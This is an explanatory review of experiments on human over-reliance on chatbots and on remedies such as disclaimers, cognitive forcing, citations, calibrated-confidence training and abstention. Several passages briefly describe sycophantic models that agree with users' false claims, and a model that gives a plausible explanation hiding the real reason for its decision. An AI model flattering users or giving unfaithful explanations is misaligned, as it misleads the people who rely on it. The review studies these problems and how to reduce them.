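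People who thought the chatbot ChatAI was objective trusted it far more, which suggests that perceived objectivity is worth targeting, though both ratings came from the same questionnaire. In a follow-up, 1,059 people read the same information from either ChatAI or a human scientist. The scientist seemed more objective and scored 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.11 for ChatAI. For both sources, text that appeared gradually seemed more objective than text shown all at once. A developer could therefore probably lower a chatbot's perceived objectivity a little by removing the animation, but this wouldn't help users identify which answers to doubt.

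Disclaimers did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which measured what people did with advice. In this experiment, 400 Americans answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many objects were in a picture. They answered each question alone and then again after advice from GPT-4o. One group saw a reminder under every piece of advice to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A second group saw the words that the model had found least probable highlighted in red or pink. For a third, the advice argued for an answer without stating it. These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

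| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer seems to have made people more selective, and it added little to the time they spent. With highlighting and implied answers, people rejected more advice, both right and wrong, although the increase for right advice could be due to chance. None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers. Their first answers had been right only 36% of the time (a low q in the formula above), so someone who rejected wrong advice often kept another wrong answer.

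The evidence that the disclaimer worked is also weak. Its effect was only narrowly significant at the 5% level, it was one of many comparisons, and the same measure showed no significant improvement on the estimation task. The disclaimer made the advice seem less helpful but not less accurate, so it apparently changed people's behaviour more than their opinion of the machine. Each person answered only four questions, and the researchers warn that people who see the same notice every day may learn to ignore it, as they do with repeated false alarms.

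*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed such trials and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, medical students who saw ChatGPT's standard warning took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not. In another, a countermeasure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective in a study of 52 mostly young and technically literate people, but it relied on their ratings and did not check whether they had read the disclaimer.

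The review distinguishes between whether a remedy might change people's suspicion of an answer, their checking of it, or their acting on it. Most studies record only whether people act on the answer. A warning can make people more suspicious without leading them to check the answer or act differently. For example, Liu and colleagues observed people who hesitated for a long time but still adopted the chatbot's ranking.

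### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step to an interface to make people think before they see or accept a machine's answer. Doctors used the idea before it was applied to AI, for instance in checklists and in pauses to consider another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were common, with 199 people and a simulated AI. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

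Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first. The researchers combined these three forcing designs in most of their analysis. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient:

| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
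| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance considerably but barely changed the overall score. Since the AI was wrong in only a quarter of cases, the figures imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. People using the forcing designs were still much worse at catching the AI's errors than people who had not seen its suggestions.

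Trust in the AI was slightly lower with cognitive forcing (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91), but the difference could be due to chance, so the designs seem to have worked mainly by interrupting people. Participants found them more complex, and the versions in which they caught the most errors tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, cognitive forcing raised the share who got both ingredients right despite a wrong suggestion from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The people most likely to accept an answer without thinking may therefore benefit least.

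A language model's answer is usually longer than the name of a suggested ingredient, and users may need help deciding what to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving a verdict, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

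The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one. Asking both kinds seemed to add nothing and may have been worse than asking one. The participants could not write anything without the AI, so the study doesn't show whether they would have produced better documents alone.

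In medicine, the simplest forcing step is for the doctor to reach a diagnosis before consulting the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second. Doctors did better with either approach than with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone. When the model alone does better than the doctor and model together, a doctor who overrides it more often will tend to do worse, unless the doctor can tell when it is wrong.

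Cognitive forcing can also make people rely on automation more, according to work cited in *Who Does What?* (2026), which adds that doctors tire of alerts. Users may likewise start clicking through a step that worked at first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that the evidence for cognitive forcing comes from single decisions, and that it is not known to have been tested against manipulative chatbot designs in longer conversations. A person who has spent an hour telling a chatbot about a divorce has more reasons to accept its verdict than someone making a single choice between rice and cauliflower.

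### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Chatbots could instead make their answers easier to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. It was right half the time. The first two columns of figures show how often participants were right. The last two combine them to estimate the overall score for models of different accuracy, assuming that people would behave the same way:

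| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong | Score if Theta is right 50% of the time | Score if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, so they increased overreliance. If Theta were right 80% of the time, though, explanations would still raise the score by about eight points, because people would accept more of its many right answers. Sources fit the pattern of the selective remedy, because they raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. But Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so accepting Theta's answer may have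 helped more than it would on ordinary questions.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. Those who did may account for much of the benefit, and 45 people wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. With sources, people spent about 11 seconds longer on a right answer and 30 seconds longer on a wrong one. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. For people who don't open the links, sources may be another reason to think the answer is reliable. The links in this experiment were genuine and relevant, which users can't always count on.

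Contradictions in an explanation let people catch an error without consulting another source. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred naturally, in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

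Citations had a less favourable effect on physicians. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with a language model. When the model was right, physicians who had been wrong switched to its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

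A supporting citation therefore added 43 right answers per 100 chances to learn from the model and removed 57 per 100 chances to be misled by it. It would raise the score only if chances to learn were at least a third more common than chances to be misled, which they probably were, given how much the physicians improved overall. But the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to say the source supported it. The comparison was also not randomized, so it can't show that the citation alone made the difference.

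Kim's participants and the physicians reacted differently to wrong answers, perhaps because a source helps only if it exposes the error. Anyone who opens a link to a page with the correct population of Brazil can see the error immediately, but a genuine medical paper may support one claim in an answer whose conclusion is wrong, and finding that out takes work. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. Effort matters even when the user knows of an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if correcting them took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

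Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, covers explanations that highlight words in the input, explanations in ordinary prose, and step-by-step reasoning. Sun distinguishes between whether an explanation reads well, whether it helps the user, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can read well without doing either of the other two. For example, if a model rejects a job applicant because of her address and then writes a sensible paragraph about her lack of experience, the paragraph will make the decision harder to challenge. Showing which areas an AI relied on may not help either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

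The thesis includes a user study that also appeared as Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*. Participants judged factual claims and an AI's verdicts on them, and could open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence whether the AI sounded certain or not and whether it was right or wrong. They used it less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak. They also tried to work out how reliable the evidence was, even though the researchers had hidden its sources. A good explanation may therefore save time but reduce checking, so a cautious developer might show the evidence first.

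These displays seem to change what people can check more than whether they think the machine is impartial, though none of these experiments reports a measure of perceived objectivity. Sources should at least remain effective longer than a fixed warning because they give new information about each answer, but users who keep finding good links may stop opening them. Liao and Sundar found that a button for checking an answer helped only people who pressed it.

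### Feedback and training for users

Users could also learn where a model tends to fail. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence within 50 rounds, but only because they found out the right answer in every round. A developer can replace some of that experience by describing the model's record. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and others in which short descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI got wrong helped people spot errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains.

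Unlike a general warning, such a description shows people which answers to reject. A user who reads "This model often miscounts objects in crowded photographs" has no reason to doubt the model's account of photosynthesis. The description also presents the model as a source with known errors, which is how the Greenwich observatory treated its astronomers, and this might weaken a general belief in the model's objectivity. But it goes out of date when the developer updates the model, and writing it requires an answer key, which personal disputes usually lack.

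General AI training might teach people to be careful with any model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

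Three doctors scored the diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given ordinary recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with ordinary recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

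The trial shows that wrong advice still misled physicians who had 20 hours of training, even on questions within their own profession. The training may still have helped. Every participant had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 participants, also recruited physicians who already had AI training. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give flawed advice to half of each group. They would also need to check whether trained physicians still accept good advice.

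The physicians' mistakes may have had little to do with perceived objectivity. They had 12.5 minutes per patient, and a plausible diagnosis from a usually competent source is reasonable evidence. Someone can know that a language model is fallible and built from human text, and still miss a well-worded error. Twenty hours of training is also a lot to ask of someone who wants to know whether a rash is serious.

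### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of teaching users to detect a model's mistakes, developers can train the model to reveal its doubts. Right-or-wrong scoring ignores stated confidence. A developer can change this by subtracting a Brier penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here c is the model's stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training with this reward could work as follows:

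1. The model answers a question and states its confidence, such as 95%.
2. A program compares the answer with the answer key.
3. If the answer is right, the reward is 1 − (0.95 − 1)² = 0.9975. If it is wrong, the reward is 0 − (0.95 − 0)² = −0.9025.
4. The developer adjusts the model's weights to make responses with higher rewards more likely, and repeats this for many questions.

Suppose the model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 60% of the time. If it states 95%, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.9975 − 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.24. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.36. No other number earns more. If p is the real chance of being right, the average reward is

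p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c equals p, and overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model can't gain by choosing a bad answer and reporting low confidence in it.

The rule also gives a higher score to a model that states lower confidence in its more doubtful answers. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and the model has a 90% chance of answering each correctly, while half are hard, and the chance is 30%. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on average and scores 0.36. One that states 90% for the easy questions and 30% for the hard ones scores (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. There is some reason to think models could learn to do this, since their internal activity already contains better information about their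 accuracy than their stated confidence does.

The guarantee covers only questions that resemble those in training and have an answer key. If a developer trained a model on chemistry and users asked it about marriage, "70%" might mean very little. Later training on human ratings might also undo the effect if raters prefer confident answers.

Users also have to respond sensibly to the numbers. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if they can't replace it with a better one, as many participants in Steyvers's experiments couldn't. An accurate percentage takes little time to read, but it might well make a chatbot seem *more* like a scientific instrument, which would be reasonable if testing had shown the figure to be reliable. The benefit would last as long as the developer kept testing each new version.

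### Declining to answer and declining to agree

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions concern local by-laws, and that the model gets 12 of these wrong. If it declines all 20, it gets 72 of the other 80 right and eight wrong. The trusting user, who still accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, then accepts about six wrong answers instead of 16. If they guess the answers to the by-law questions and get half right, their score rises from 80 to 81. If they look them up and get 18 of the 20 right, it rises to 89.

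In this example the user is as deferential as before and sees the machine in the same way, but gets less bad advice. That makes abstention attractive for people who ignore warnings and never open sources, but it has to be selective. If the model declined 20 questions at random and the user guessed the answers, the score would fall to 74. Developers who make a model decline more often may also lose users, since a person who gets no answer can ask another chatbot that will guess.

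Training a model not to be swayed by the user's opinion requires a different reward. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, for example, a developer can reward the model for giving the tenant the same verdict on the same facts, whichever side the tenant favours. A model could satisfy this rule by always siding with landlords, so the training must include cases with known answers. It also needs cases where the user offers new evidence, or the model may learn to keep its verdict even when the evidence should change it.

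Making a chatbot disagree more often doesn't help much by itself. The mildly sycophantic chatbot in the earlier example confirmed 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so its agreement multiplied the odds of a claim by 1.5 and its objection divided them by 4. Suppose that training lowers both rates by 30 points, to 60% and 30%. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 2, which is a small improvement, but an objection divides them by only 1.75, because the chatbot now objects to many true claims. If training instead lowered the rates to 88% and 30%, agreement would multiply the odds by about 2.9 and an objection would divide them by about 5.8. Agreement with false claims falls by the same amount in both cases, so a developer who measures only that drop can't tell them apart.

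Users may not welcome a better chatbot. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted an accuracy-first chatbot less than an ordinary one, and people in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw disagreement as bias. Training a model to be more impartial could therefore make it seem *less* objective. This might reduce deference, but for a bad reason, and it could drive people towards a chatbot that flatters them.

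### Showing several voices

Most remedies still give the user one answer from one apparent speaker. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing several personas at once, each with its own perspective or expertise. The personas could appear side by side and would typically share one underlying model. The proposal draws on games such as *World of Warcraft*, in which players choose among distinct roles and no single character speaks for the whole game.

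They argue that a single polished reply looks complete, so the user has no reason to compare views or look for gaps. They also connect deference with the perception that chatbots are neutral. When the woman asks whether to move her father into a care home, one persona could argue for his independence and another for her need to rest. She would then see the value judgement and have to make it herself. Of these remedies, this one most directly targets the belief that the machine has no standpoint.

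The proposal comes from a review that included no new trial and describes such interfaces as under-evaluated. It has some indirect support from Kim's finding that people were more willing to reject an answer when they could see it contradict itself. But the people who noticed that the Brazilian figures didn't add up could check the arithmetic themselves. A user who can't judge between two personas may pick the one they already agree with and feel they have considered both sides.

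Using several personas could also increase misplaced deference. If three personas agree, a user may treat this as three independent opinions, although one model wrote them all and they share its errors. A panel can also look more impartial than a single speaker even when one developer chose every member. The personas may not stay distinct, since the review cites evidence that models drift away from an assigned persona within about eight conversation turns.

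Reading three replies takes longer than reading one, and the extra time seems more worthwhile when choosing a care home than when looking up the boiling point of ethanol. On a factual question, a persona that defends a wrong answer for the sake of variety would probably lower the user's score. The care home question has no score, so a trial would have to measure something else, such as whether people can explain the case against their own decision or still endorse it six months later.
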